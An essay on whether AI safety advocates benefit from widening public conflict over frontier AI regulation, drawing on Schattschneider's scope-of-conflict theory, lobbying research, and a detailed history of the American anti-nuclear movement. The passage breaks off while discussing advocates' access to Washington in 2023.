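# Whether AI safety advocates gain or lose from a wider public fight over frontier AI

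## The rule that the weaker side gains from a wider fight

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and, by extension, the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers, campaigners and officials think these models could do severe harm, either because people might misuse them, for instance to build a biological weapon, or because the models might act in ways their developers cannot control. Safety advocates are the people and groups who want rules to prevent harm this severe.

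Safety advocates disagree about what the rules should be. Many want fairly modest technical rules that would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, report serious incidents to a public authority, and open their safety practices to outside auditors. Such a law has to define which models it covers, for example with a compute threshold, which would apply the rules only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Other advocates want to pause the development of more capable models until somebody can show that they are safe. Either way, the advocates want the law to bind companies that have far more money and more lobbyists than they do.

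AI safety advocates can work as insiders, who influence decisions through direct access to decision-makers, or as outsiders, who rely on public pressure. The best-known argument for working as an outsider comes from political science and is older than the AI industry.

### Schattschneider's argument

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, made the argument in his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He had tried out the main idea in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. Schattschneider held that if Tom and Dick have a dispute and Harry joins in, the balance between Tom and Dick changes no matter what Harry does. The scope of a conflict, meaning how many people and groups take part and which ones, is therefore likely to decide how it ends. This also means that someone who knows the balance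 of forces in a small dispute can settle the result beforehand by keeping everyone else out.

The two sides therefore have opposite interests in publicity. The side that is winning in private wants to keep the matter private. Schattschneider thought that appeals to free enterprise, localism and privacy often help it do so, while appeals to equality, justice and free speech tend to draw outsiders in. In his account, pressure on government begins when the losers of a private conflict find their situation intolerable and turn to public authority for relief.

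In the book he compared politics to a street fight with a crowd around it. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes that quotes the book at length, he thought it "extremely unlikely that both sides will be reinforced equally" as the crowd grows. In an example from the same notes, a quarrel that moves from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3,500,000 grows 3,500 times in scope. So advocates can widen a conflict (draw new participants into it) just by moving the decision from a city council to a state legislature, or from there to Congress. An accident or a scandal may also widen it without any action by advocates.

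Schattschneider gave the losing side a reason to try widening a fight. A card player who is certain to lose with the hand he holds has a reason to ask for new cards, even if they turn out to be bad. Readers often take from this a somewhat stronger rule than his reasoning supports, that the weaker side gains from a wider fight. Schattschneider told his audience in 1957 that he was offering a way of looking at politics, which nobody could prove. Expecting the weaker side to gain requires further assumptions about who joins the fight and what they want.

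### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and describe no actual dispute. Let the industry have a strength of 10 and the safety advocates a strength of 4, and let the greater strength win. In private the industry wins every time. Now 100 people join, each with a strength of 1, and *x* of them side with the advocates. The advocates win a majority if

4 + *x* > 10 + (100 − *x*),

which is to say if *x* is more than 53. They began with less than half of the industry's strength, and yet they need only slightly more than half of the newcomers.

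The share of newcomers the advocates need depends on how many join. If ten joined, the advocates would need nine of them, but if 1,000 joined, they would need 504, or barely over 50 percent. A large enough crowd makes the original difference in strength almost irrelevant, which is the main mathematical argument for going public. The same arithmetic is a reason to be wary of a small widening, which exposes the advocates to a new audience while most of the industry's lead remains.

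Suppose that 65 of the 100 side with the advocates, who now lead by 69 to 45 and can win a vote. Suppose also that only one in five of those 65 wants the advocates' original technical proposal, while the rest joined because of some other grievance against the industry. Then 13 newcomers and the 4 original advocates want the proposal, which is only 17 of the coalition's 69 members.

Suppose instead that 60 newcomers side with the advocates. The advocates then lead by 64 to 50, but 64 out of 114 is only about 56 percent, so the proposal fails if the institution requires 60 percent. Such requirements are common in American legislation. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Congress needs two thirds in each chamber to override a president's veto. In the example, a 60 percent threshold raises the number of newcomers the advocates need from 54 to 65, and a two-thirds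 threshold raises it to 72.

### What has to be true for the rule to work

The most obvious condition is that the newcomers lean toward the advocates. A favorable opinion poll does not establish this, because the people who answer polls and the people who join political fights are different groups. Schattschneider wrote, as Wikisum quotes him, that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent," meaning that business groups dominate organized lobbying and that people of higher status are more likely to join associations. A fight can therefore spread from a few companies to a few hundred trade associations without reaching the public. Schattschneider put his hopes in competition between political parties, which have to win elections and so have to care about people who belong to no group.

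The newcomers also have to stay. A bill can take several years to become law, and the agency that carries it out may then spend years more on the detailed rules. In the example with 65 supporters, if 25 of them get bored or move on to other causes in that time, the advocates fall behind by 44 to 45, assuming that the industry keeps its supporters. That assumption is realistic enough, since people whose income depends on a decision follow it to the end.

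The rule also assumes that the stronger side is not as good at recruiting. If the industry persuades 12 of the advocates' 65 newcomers to change sides, the advocates' lead of 69 to 45 becomes a tie at 57, because each convert takes one supporter from the advocates and adds one to the industry. Money that bought access to officials in the private dispute can buy advertising in the public one. Schattschneider's reasoning explains why the losing side would want to involve the public, but the other side can appeal to the public too.

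The 17 out of 69 illustrate the last condition, and Schattschneider gave it a whole chapter, *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960). Any population can divide along many lines, and these lines compete. If people stop dividing over one question and start dividing over another, former enemies end up on the same side. "He who determines what politics is about runs the country," he wrote. In his account, renewed hostility between North and South in the 1890s split the western and southern branches of the Populist movement, an agrarian revolt against the established parties, without anyone having to refute the Populists. Schattschneider thought a bigger, irrelevant quarrel of this sort was more dangerous to any faction than a direct attack by its opponents.

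A group with a technical proposal can also be endangered by its allies. Schattschneider observed that a successful alignment collects a large body of hangers-on, and he asked what other uses people can make of the power it wins. In a dispute about AI, the hangers-on might care about jobs, electricity prices or the effect of chatbots on children. These are good reasons to be angry with AI companies, but people who have them may have no view on how auditors should test a model for dangerous capabilities. The advocates can try to keep such people out and perhaps never reach 54, or welcome them and accept that the coalition will use its votes for what most of its members want. Wikisum quotes Schattschneider's warning that a wider conflict may have consequences "extremely distasteful to the original participants". His example was the Democratic Party after 1932, when a flood of new members came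 into conflict with the old party organizations. The movement against nuclear power, from the 1960s to the 1980s, is a completed case in which to look for the same effect. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, has objected to building a mass movement for AI safety.

### Business influence in quiet and noisy politics

Political scientists have since looked for evidence on one part of Schattschneider's argument, whether companies lose influence when the public starts to pay attention. They call this attention salience, meaning how much weight the public gives to an issue, as distinct from which side it favors. Much of the disagreement in the research depends on this distinction.

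In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' will. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganization, but the rules have low political salience, meaning that few voters follow them. Politicians therefore gain little from mastering the subject and usually defer to the managers who know it. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog review of the book, the four countries ended up with the rules their business elites preferred, and differences between the countries reflected differences in what those elites wanted. Culpepper attributed the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and gave little weight to campaign donations. He contrasted takeovers with executive pay, which voters do care about.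 *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper made a claim close to Schattschneider's rule. He wrote that groups with fewer economic resources could win on issues where they attracted public attention and concern by drawing media coverage. His Swiss examples are votes on popular initiatives, which are proposals that citizens put on the ballot. A united business community lost the votes on immigration and executive pay.

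Business won the vote on an inheritance tax, however. Its associations described the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms, newspapers repeated the description, and the public turned against the initiative. The richer side won more support even though the fight was wide and public. Culpepper connected such victories with unity among companies. When companies disagree, their associations cannot dominate the press in the same way, and a government can play one firm off against another, as the British government did with large banks during its reforms after the financial crisis. The outcome of a dispute over frontier AI therefore depends partly on whether the developers are united.

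A second difficulty for the rule in Culpepper's review concerns insiders. Danish trade unions have used quiet politics successfully because they belong to the networks where elites bargain. Quiet politics favors insiders, so a safety advocate whom a minister listens to may have more to lose from publicity than a company does. Noisy politics in its populist form also rejects expertise, which Culpepper counts among the most valuable resources of business. Safety advocates rely on expertise at least as much, since their case rests on technical claims about harms that mostly have not happened yet. I doubt that a public that has stopped listening to the industry's engineers would listen to the advocates' engineers.

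Mark Smith looked instead at issues on which business was united and the public was often watching. For *American Business and Political Power* (2000), he examined postwar lawmaking through the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. According to the journal American Affairs, he covered well over two thousand issues and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Smith's explanation is that companies tend to unite over the subjects the press covers most heavily, such as taxes, air pollution and liability for defective products, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. Drawing on the same work, Baumgartner and Mahoney added in *Gaining Government Allies* (2002) that the Chamber recruits allies in government but also seems to attract a large and determined set of opponents.

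Smith's finding supports the rule only in part. Public disagreement defeated the Chamber, and publicity gave business no trouble where the public agreed with it. His research also suggests how companies can bring about such agreement. Smith argued that business gains most when it works with think tanks and similar organizations to shape what Americans believe government should do. Winning people over this way is slow, and much of the work can take place before anyone has introduced a bill. Unity and publicity also tend to occur together on the issues he studied, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from each.

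### Most fights change nothing

Culpepper and Smith each chose issues of a particular kind. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tried to study ordinary fights in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008). They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade relations with China to the rate at which a federal health program pays clinical social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

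Sixty percent of the campaigns studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary. Baumgartner and colleagues found no correlation between what a side spent and whether it won, the university magazine UNC Endeavors reported. One of the best single predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. The team also found that about 40 percent of the advocates were government officials, who worked alongside the lobbyists on their side.

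These results fit poorly with the rule that the weaker side gains from a wider fight. Schattschneider's street fight ends with a winner, but the typical Washington fight ends in a stalemate, which favors whoever prefers the status quo. Safety advocates who want a new law can double or triple their supporters, grow well past a majority, and still get nothing. In the terms of the invented example, the advantage of the status quo works like a higher threshold. The same advantage would help advocates who were defending an existing state law against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a wide but inconclusive fight would leave the state law in place.

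It is also unclear which side newcomers will join. In Schattschneider's view, as Baumgartner and Mahoney describe it, officials step in when those with few resources ask for help. But their own early analysis of 25 of the issues, with 575 advocates, which they called preliminary, suggested that a coalition's combined resources did more to determine whether officials supported it than the resources of any one member. A weak group could therefore benefit by joining a strong coalition. But if officials generally prefer the coalition that is already stronger, a wider fight may increase its lead. The later synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change* says the lobbying community reflects elite interests so strongly that its makeup would have to change dramatically before the balance of power did.

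The finding about money is also disputed. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts it with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 leading industries on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions. Those positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did. The two results are compatible if money makes little difference in an average fight but the very largest interests are an exception. This would be bad news for safety advocates, because the biggest AI developers and their investors resemble Gilens and Page's top tier more than an average participant in a random sample. Complete obscurity cannot explain Gilens and Page's result, because pollsters had thought these issues worth asking the public about.

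On balance, the research supports a narrower claim than the popular rule. Companies are most likely to get the policies they want when the public is paying little attention, and they lose some of that advantage when attention grows. Whether their opponents get what they want depends on which way public opinion leans, how united the companies are, and whether the goal is to change a policy or keep one.

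### What to ask of a particular fight

When a fight over AI grows, safety advocates can gain in one respect and lose in another, so a record of wins and losses is too coarse to judge how they fare. The first thing to examine is access, meaning whether more decision-makers were willing to meet the advocates afterwards, or whether going public lost them the meetings they already had. The second is the outcome, which includes the laws that passed and those the advocates helped to block, since stopping a bill they oppose may be worth as much as passing one they support.

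Another factor is technical precision, or how closely a rule's definitions, thresholds and duties match the risk it is meant to reduce. A legislature might pass a popular AI safety law whose compute threshold exempts the most dangerous models, or one that requires an audit without giving the auditor access to the model. The advocates' coalition would count the law as a win, even though the small group that wanted the original proposal would not have got it.

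## The movement against nuclear power, 1960s to 1980s

American opponents of nuclear power began in much the same position as AI safety advocates. A small group of companies and officials decided which reactors to build and how safe they had to be, and few outsiders knew enough to object. By the end of the 1970s, judges, state legislators, voters and tens of thousands of protesters had joined the dispute, and electric utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Researchers still disagree about how far the opposition caused the orders to stop, and a separate question is whether the opponents got the safety rules some of them had asked for.

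### A regulator that also promoted reactors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors. From then on the AEC had to both encourage utilities to build reactors and judge whether each one was safe enough to license. A history on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work, lists promoting nuclear power, regulating its safety and maintaining public confidence as goals of the AEC. Together, these goals gave the AEC a reason to keep its doubts about safety private.

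Congress supervised the AEC through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Power Magazine describes this as a way around the usual structure, in which several committees share a subject and check one another. In 1951 the Senate gave three members of the joint committee seats on its appropriations committee for atomic matters, so the program's supporters also helped to fund it. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), the committee and the AEC made many basic decisions in private and announced them afterwards. The article connects this habit with a later weakness of the industry, which was that Congress had never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its main source of electricity. The industry's allies had not needed a public mandate while they were getting their way in private, and they lacked one when the public turned against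 them.

Local opponents in this period were badly outmatched. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* followed a group of residents on Long Island, New York, who were fighting a planned plant but expected the licensing board to approve it. The article listed their opponents as the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reactor and fuel suppliers, large financial institutions and the main utilities, all working together.

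### From a technical hearing to mass protest

Much of the early dissent concerned emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless pumps quickly supply more water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The AEC issued interim criteria for the cooling systems in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of scientists and engineers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought the criteria were inadequate and wanted a halt to new operating licenses.

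The AEC agreed to a public hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one side consisted of the AEC's regulatory staff, all four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities. A coalition of sixty citizens' groups opposed them, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees.

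The opponents had unexpected help. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019) recounts that the group did not know at first that anyone inside the nuclear community shared its position. Its members then met scientists at the government's own laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho and found that many had similar doubts, although the scientists avoided the group's more alarming language. The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, preferred to keep such differences private. They wrote to the AEC's chairman, in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive their advice only in written consensus reports. A hearing with cross-examination made it harder to keep the disagreement private.

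At the end of 1973 the AEC replaced the interim criteria with stricter ones. The final rule lowered the temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and added a limit on how much of the metal could oxidize. The opponents did not get their halt to licensing, but they got a rule directed at the risk they had raised, and it was more technically precise than most of the movement's later results. The rule remained in federal regulations for decades.

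Some opponents had already gone to court. In a 1973 complaint, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others argued that the AEC had ignored both its safety advisers and the heads of its own cooling research (summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). They asked a judge to shut down the affected plants, but the plants kept running.

A lawsuit that was not directly about accidents had a greater effect. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took full effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had until recently considered only radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). Residents sued over a plant on Chesapeake Bay, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The court held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the AEC had to examine environmental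 harm on its own initiative at every important stage, and could not "simply sit back, like an umpire," and wait for somebody to object. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling implicitly applied to every other federal agency.

After the ruling, the AEC had to hire more staff and reorganize its licensing work, and opponents gained new grounds for challenging a plant. But the ruling required the AEC to study matters such as the effect of warm water on a bay, and did nothing to improve equipment such as cooling pumps. It gave opponents more leverage over the industry than any other decision, yet it had little to do with the danger that worried the dissenting engineers.

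Congress voted in 1974 to break up the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Critics of the AEC's double role had wanted this, but the oil crisis had also given the government a reason to put its energy research in one agency. The joint committee lost its powers in 1977, and several ordinary committees divided its work.

By then the movement had two wings, as Williams describes in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*. One worked through hearings and ballot measures, and the other through nonviolent action at plant sites. The second became famous at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested 1,414 people in May 1977 after the Clamshell Alliance, a network of local groups, occupied the construction site. Most of the occupiers wanted no reactor at all, so a lower temperature limit would not have satisfied them. Seabrook's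 owners eventually gave up one of the two planned reactors and opened the other in 1990, two years after the plant's main owner went bankrupt.

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania widened the conflict more than any other event. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the pumps back, and about half of the core melted. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945 1985* reports that the governor urged pregnant women and children to leave the area, and that officials mistakenly warned for days of a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. The experts' statements alarmed the public as much as the reactor did. That September, about 200,000 people attended an antinuclear rally in New York.

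Three Mile Island also exposed a limit of the earlier technical fight. Both sides in the cooling hearing had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident began with a small leak and confused operators. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) had reported on a technical study that criticized licensing for examining a few "highly stylized accidents" in great detail and neglecting others.

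### Press coverage and new venues

The best-known academic account of these events builds directly on Schattschneider. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) outlined a study of how powerful economic interests lose, with civilian nuclear power as one of eight issues. They tracked attention and tone by coding entries in the Readers' Guide, an index of American magazines, and in the New York Times. They tracked institutions using records of Congress, regulatory data and a directory of associations. They also collected stock indices and measures of the underlying problem, which they called reality checks. These data let them examine whether attention had grown because the problem was worse or because people had begun to see it differently.

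In their account, officials and companies had established a policy monopoly, meaning they controlled both the institution that made the decisions and how people understood the subject. The accepted picture in the 1950s was of cheap power and progress. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarizes how the monopoly broke down. Environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns from the late 1960s, and by the 1970s negative articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up the issue, and they became more critical. These changes reinforced each other. Each new venue (an institution that can make a binding decision) gave critics a platform, and the resulting coverage drew in more venues.

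The study's data analysis is simple, as Baumgartner and Jones wrote, and consists mostly of trends over time. These trends can show that press coverage turned against the industry before Three Mile Island, but not that the coverage caused the decline in reactor orders, because reporters may also have turned critical when reactors began to run late and over budget.

Cairney also distinguishes between taking a technical proposal to the general public and taking it to a court or another committee. An earlier study by Roger Cobb and Charles Elder found that an issue reaches the public through broad symbols, and that technical discussion puts most people off. Opponents can use narrower arguments in a court or committee. The nuclear case fits this fairly well. Sixty citizens' groups could argue about cladding temperatures through a few physicists at a hearing, but the difference between 2,300 and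 2,200 degrees could not have drawn enough protesters to fill a construction site.

### California's moratorium and Austria's ban

Nuclear waste shows more clearly what happens to a technical concern as it becomes law. Spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and in the 1970s no country had a permanent place to put it. In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have required the legislature to approve new reactors' safety systems and waste storage by a two-thirds vote. It would also have forced existing plants to run at reduced power if they failed to meet the conditions, and it challenged the federal cap on the industry's liability for accidents.

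Voters rejected the measure by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. So when opponents of nuclear power took their dispute to the electorate, most voters sided with the industry.

A few days before the June vote, however, California had enacted three milder laws. One barred new plants until the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste," as quoted in Casebriefsco's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation*. It did not apply to existing plants or those under construction. The legislators presumably wanted to offer voters a more moderate choice. If so, opponents of nuclear power gained from a campaign they lost, because the threat of Proposition 15 made a conditional moratorium look reasonable.

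The industry then tried to have federal law override the state law. In 1979 a trial court agreed that the state had intruded on a field of federal regulation (Environmental Law Reporter, *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n*, 1979). The Supreme Court disagreed in 1983. Tarlock (1983) noted in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that the unanimous decision surprised many observers, because the Court had deferred to federal nuclear regulators in two other cases that term.

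Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), a state's power to block a nuclear plant depended on its reason for doing so. Only the federal government could regulate radiation hazards, but states kept their traditional power over whether they needed a power plant and what it would cost. California had argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down early, which made it a bad investment, and the Court accepted this as the law's purpose. A state that banned reactors because they were unsafe would have lost. The article *PG&E and Silkwood* says that the moratorium rested "ostensibly" on economics, and the timing of the 1976 laws supports that choice of word.

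The moratorium blocked new reactors in California for decades, which prevented any accidents they might have had and any waste they would have produced. It changed nothing at the plants that already had permission, including how safely they were run. Diablo Canyon, which lies near an earthquake fault, stayed under federal safety rules and began operating in 1985. The state could not have ordered a stronger valve or better training for its operators. The moratorium's stated condition addressed the waste problem precisely, but the law did not lead to a disposal site.

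Austria had built a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but in a national referendum in November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters opposed switching it on. Kirchhof, comparing nuclear disputes in several countries, notes that protests abroad had helped to inspire the vote and that the reactor never supplied the grid. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had suggested that he might resign if he lost, which gave some conservatives who favored nuclear power a reason to vote no. Schattschneider described this displacement of one conflict by another, though here it helped the weaker side. Parliament banned nuclear electricity the following month.

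An outright ban is harder to get around than a technical rule, because a company can hardly run a reactor while obeying the wording of the ban. But Austria had to get its electricity elsewhere, and utilities later opened a coal and gas plant at nearby Dürnrohr that used power lines built for the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

### Whether protest stopped nuclear power

*Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that American utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974, another 15 by the end of 1977, and none after that. Between 1970 and 1989 they canceled 134 reactors, which made up more than half of the capacity they had ordered, after spending over $15 billion on them.

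Reactor orders had already stopped and utilities had canceled dozens of plants by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the popular story that the accident ended the building of reactors is wrong. The mass occupation of Seabrook in 1977 also came too late to explain most of the decline. If opponents caused the decline, they did so mainly through the hearings and lawsuits of the early 1970s.

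Slower growth in electricity demand is the strongest rival explanation. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. Use grew by only about a quarter in the ten years after 1973, which left utilities with half-built plants they no longer needed. They canceled coal plants in these years too, although coal had no protest movement of comparable size.

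High interest rates made matters worse, and their effect grew with delay, which makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose a reactor needs $1 billion of labor and materials, which the utility pays for in equal amounts at the end of each year. If construction takes six years and the utility borrows at 8 percent, it owes about $1.22 billion when the plant opens.

| Construction time | Debt at 8 percent interest | Debt at 12 percent interest |
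|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.22 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.58 billion | $2.01 billion |

The delay alone adds $0.36 billion and the higher interest rate alone adds $0.13 billion, but together they add $0.79 billion, about $0.30 billion more than the sum of their separate effects. An opponent's lawsuit that would have been an irritation in 1965 could be ruinous in 1980, so it makes little sense to divide the damage between protest and the economy.

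Delmas and Heiman argue that opposition did matter, because American institutions gave opponents a way to influence policy. They place policies on a line from pro-nuclear to antinuclear. Congress has a preferred point on the line and tolerates a range around it, and courts can move policy anywhere within that range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 is the most pro-nuclear policy and 10 the most antinuclear. In the 1960s Congress prefers 2 and tolerates anything from 1 to 3, so judges who would like 5 can move policy only to 3. In the 1970s Congress prefers 5 and, because its members are divided, tolerates anything from 3 to 7, so judges who would now like 8 can move policy to 7.

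In this example, Congress moved by three points and policy moved by four. The extra point comes from disagreement in Congress, which gave the courts more room to act. The research on lobbying in Washington suggested that a wide, inconclusive fight protects existing policy, but here a divided legislature helped the challengers because they could turn to the courts.

The paper compares the United States with France, which also had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. But French activists had almost no access to the courts, and the government kept building. Only two French plants were canceled, and nuclear power came to supply more than 75 percent of the country's electricity, compared with at most 20 percent in the United States. The comparison suggests that access to the courts mattered, but it does not isolate that effect, because France also had a state-owned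 utility that could borrow with government backing and very little oil or gas of its own.

Another problem is that the model has only one line, so a rule that makes reactors safer and a delay that makes them unaffordable both count as a move toward 10. The model can therefore explain why the industry declined, but it can't show whether anyone was safer as a result.

### The dispute over construction costs

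*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. It reports that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in some countries and periods. It concludes that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If it had one, American protesters would deserve less of the credit or blame for what happened in the United States. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, one of the three co-authors attributed much of the American increase to delays after Three Mile Island, which affected about a third of the fleet. He also wrote that the United States stopped building as a result, though utilities had placed their last orders before the accident.

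Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if a plant were built in a single night. In the invented example above, the overnight cost is $1 billion in every case, so it does not show the effect of delay. They also accused the study of using data selectively and overlooking problems with the French figures. Grubler had earlier found that French costs rose as the country gained experience. If he is right, costs can rise even where protesters have little influence, though the American increase was steeper.

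*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labor, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of this, and poor productivity on building sites also mattered a great deal. Some of the soft costs may still come from regulation, since a crew that has to redo its work after a rule changes needs supervisors for longer.

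On this evidence, nuclear power was already a weak investment and opposition made it worse. Slower demand and high interest rates would probably have ended the boom of the early 1970s even without protests, but some of the half-built plants would probably have opened if there had been no lawsuits or rule changes.

### Safety gains and replacement fuels

The movement's defenders can point to safety reforms as well as canceled plants. Opponents obtained the stricter cooling rule, and their criticism of the AEC's double role helped bring about a separate safety regulator. They were also right about some things on which officials had been confident. In 1974 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the AEC that its large new study of reactor accidents seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety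 Report*). In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

After the accident the commission required better control rooms, operator training and evacuation plans, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. According to commission figures cited by the Progressive Policy Institute, plants came to activate their safety systems only a tenth as often as they had 22 years earlier. The think tank favors nuclear power, so it has no reason to flatter the movement. But the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from public pressure. Utilities also had their own reasons to train operators after seeing another utility lose a billion-dollar reactor in a morning.

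The evacuation rule was a real safety requirement, but it also gave local opponents a way to keep a reactor from operating, as happened at Shoreham on Long Island. The plant was nearly complete in 1983 when the county declared that it could not evacuate the area and refused to take part in planning. The utility eventually agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar.

These gains have to be weighed against the harm from whatever replaced nuclear power. Coal plants kill people through air pollution even when they run normally. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear plants prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee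 Valley in the 1980s* (Severnini, 2017) examines what happened after a public utility shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns. Coal plants replaced most of the lost output, particle pollution rose near them, and babies in the most affected places appear to have weighed less at birth.

Such estimates do not apply to all 134 canceled reactors, because many would have served demand that never appeared, and nothing replaced them. For the rest, the alternative was usually coal, which likely did considerable harm. The people who would breathe the smoke from a distant coal plant had no particular reason to join either side, unlike the protesters at Seabrook, who could see the reactor they were opposing.

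### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of these mechanisms also apply to AI. Outsiders in the cooling dispute became much more credible once it emerged that government scientists shared their doubts, and AI safety advocates could gain credibility in the same way if researchers inside the companies share theirs. Because the nuclear industry relied on a closed circle of officials, it later lacked broad support, and any AI developer that does the same runs that risk. The California case shows that a state may save a restriction from preemption by basing it on a power that states already have, though the law may then have to leave out the danger that led people to demand it.

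The differences are larger, and most of them favor the AI companies. A utility needed federal permission to build a reactor and again to operate it, so opponents could take part in the licensing process and appeal the decision. Federal law does not require a license to train an AI model. The physicists at the cooling hearing wanted to tighten an existing regulator's rules, but AI safety advocates usually have to persuade a legislature to create legal duties first. That takes a larger coalition and exposes the proposal to more bargaining.

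Delay also affects AI developers differently than it affected the nuclear industry. A reactor stood in one place for decades and earned nothing until it was finished, while a developer can train a model in months, copy it at little cost and move the next training run elsewhere. Data centers resemble reactors more closely than models do, because they are large, immobile and dependent on local permits. Opponents of nuclear power also benefited because demand for electricity had stopped growing. Companies that expect demand to grow have a strong reason to wait out a lawsuit or pay for it.

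When a utility gave up a reactor and burned coal instead, the coal caused other harms, but the danger of a meltdown at that site was gone. If one AI developer stops and a less careful competitor builds a similar model, the original danger remains and may be greater. A rule that stops only some AI developers could therefore fail to reduce the danger it was meant to address.

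## Access to government, 2023 to 2026

AI safety advocates started with more access to government than the residents who fought nuclear plants in the 1960s, who faced a government that had already taken the industry's side. In 2023 people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI worked in Senate offices and advised the British government, and the United States began to require reports on the largest models. By the end of 2025 a new president had revoked the reporting requirement, and his adviser on AI was accusing one of the more cautious companies of fearmongering. The common summary that safety advocates went from insiders to outsiders in two years is roughly right about the White House, but it overstates their success in 2023. It also leaves out 2026, when the same administration brought back several ideas it had thrown out.

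### Posts and meetings in 2023

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The nonprofit paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had long tried to interest Washington in the possibility of future AI systems threatening human survival.

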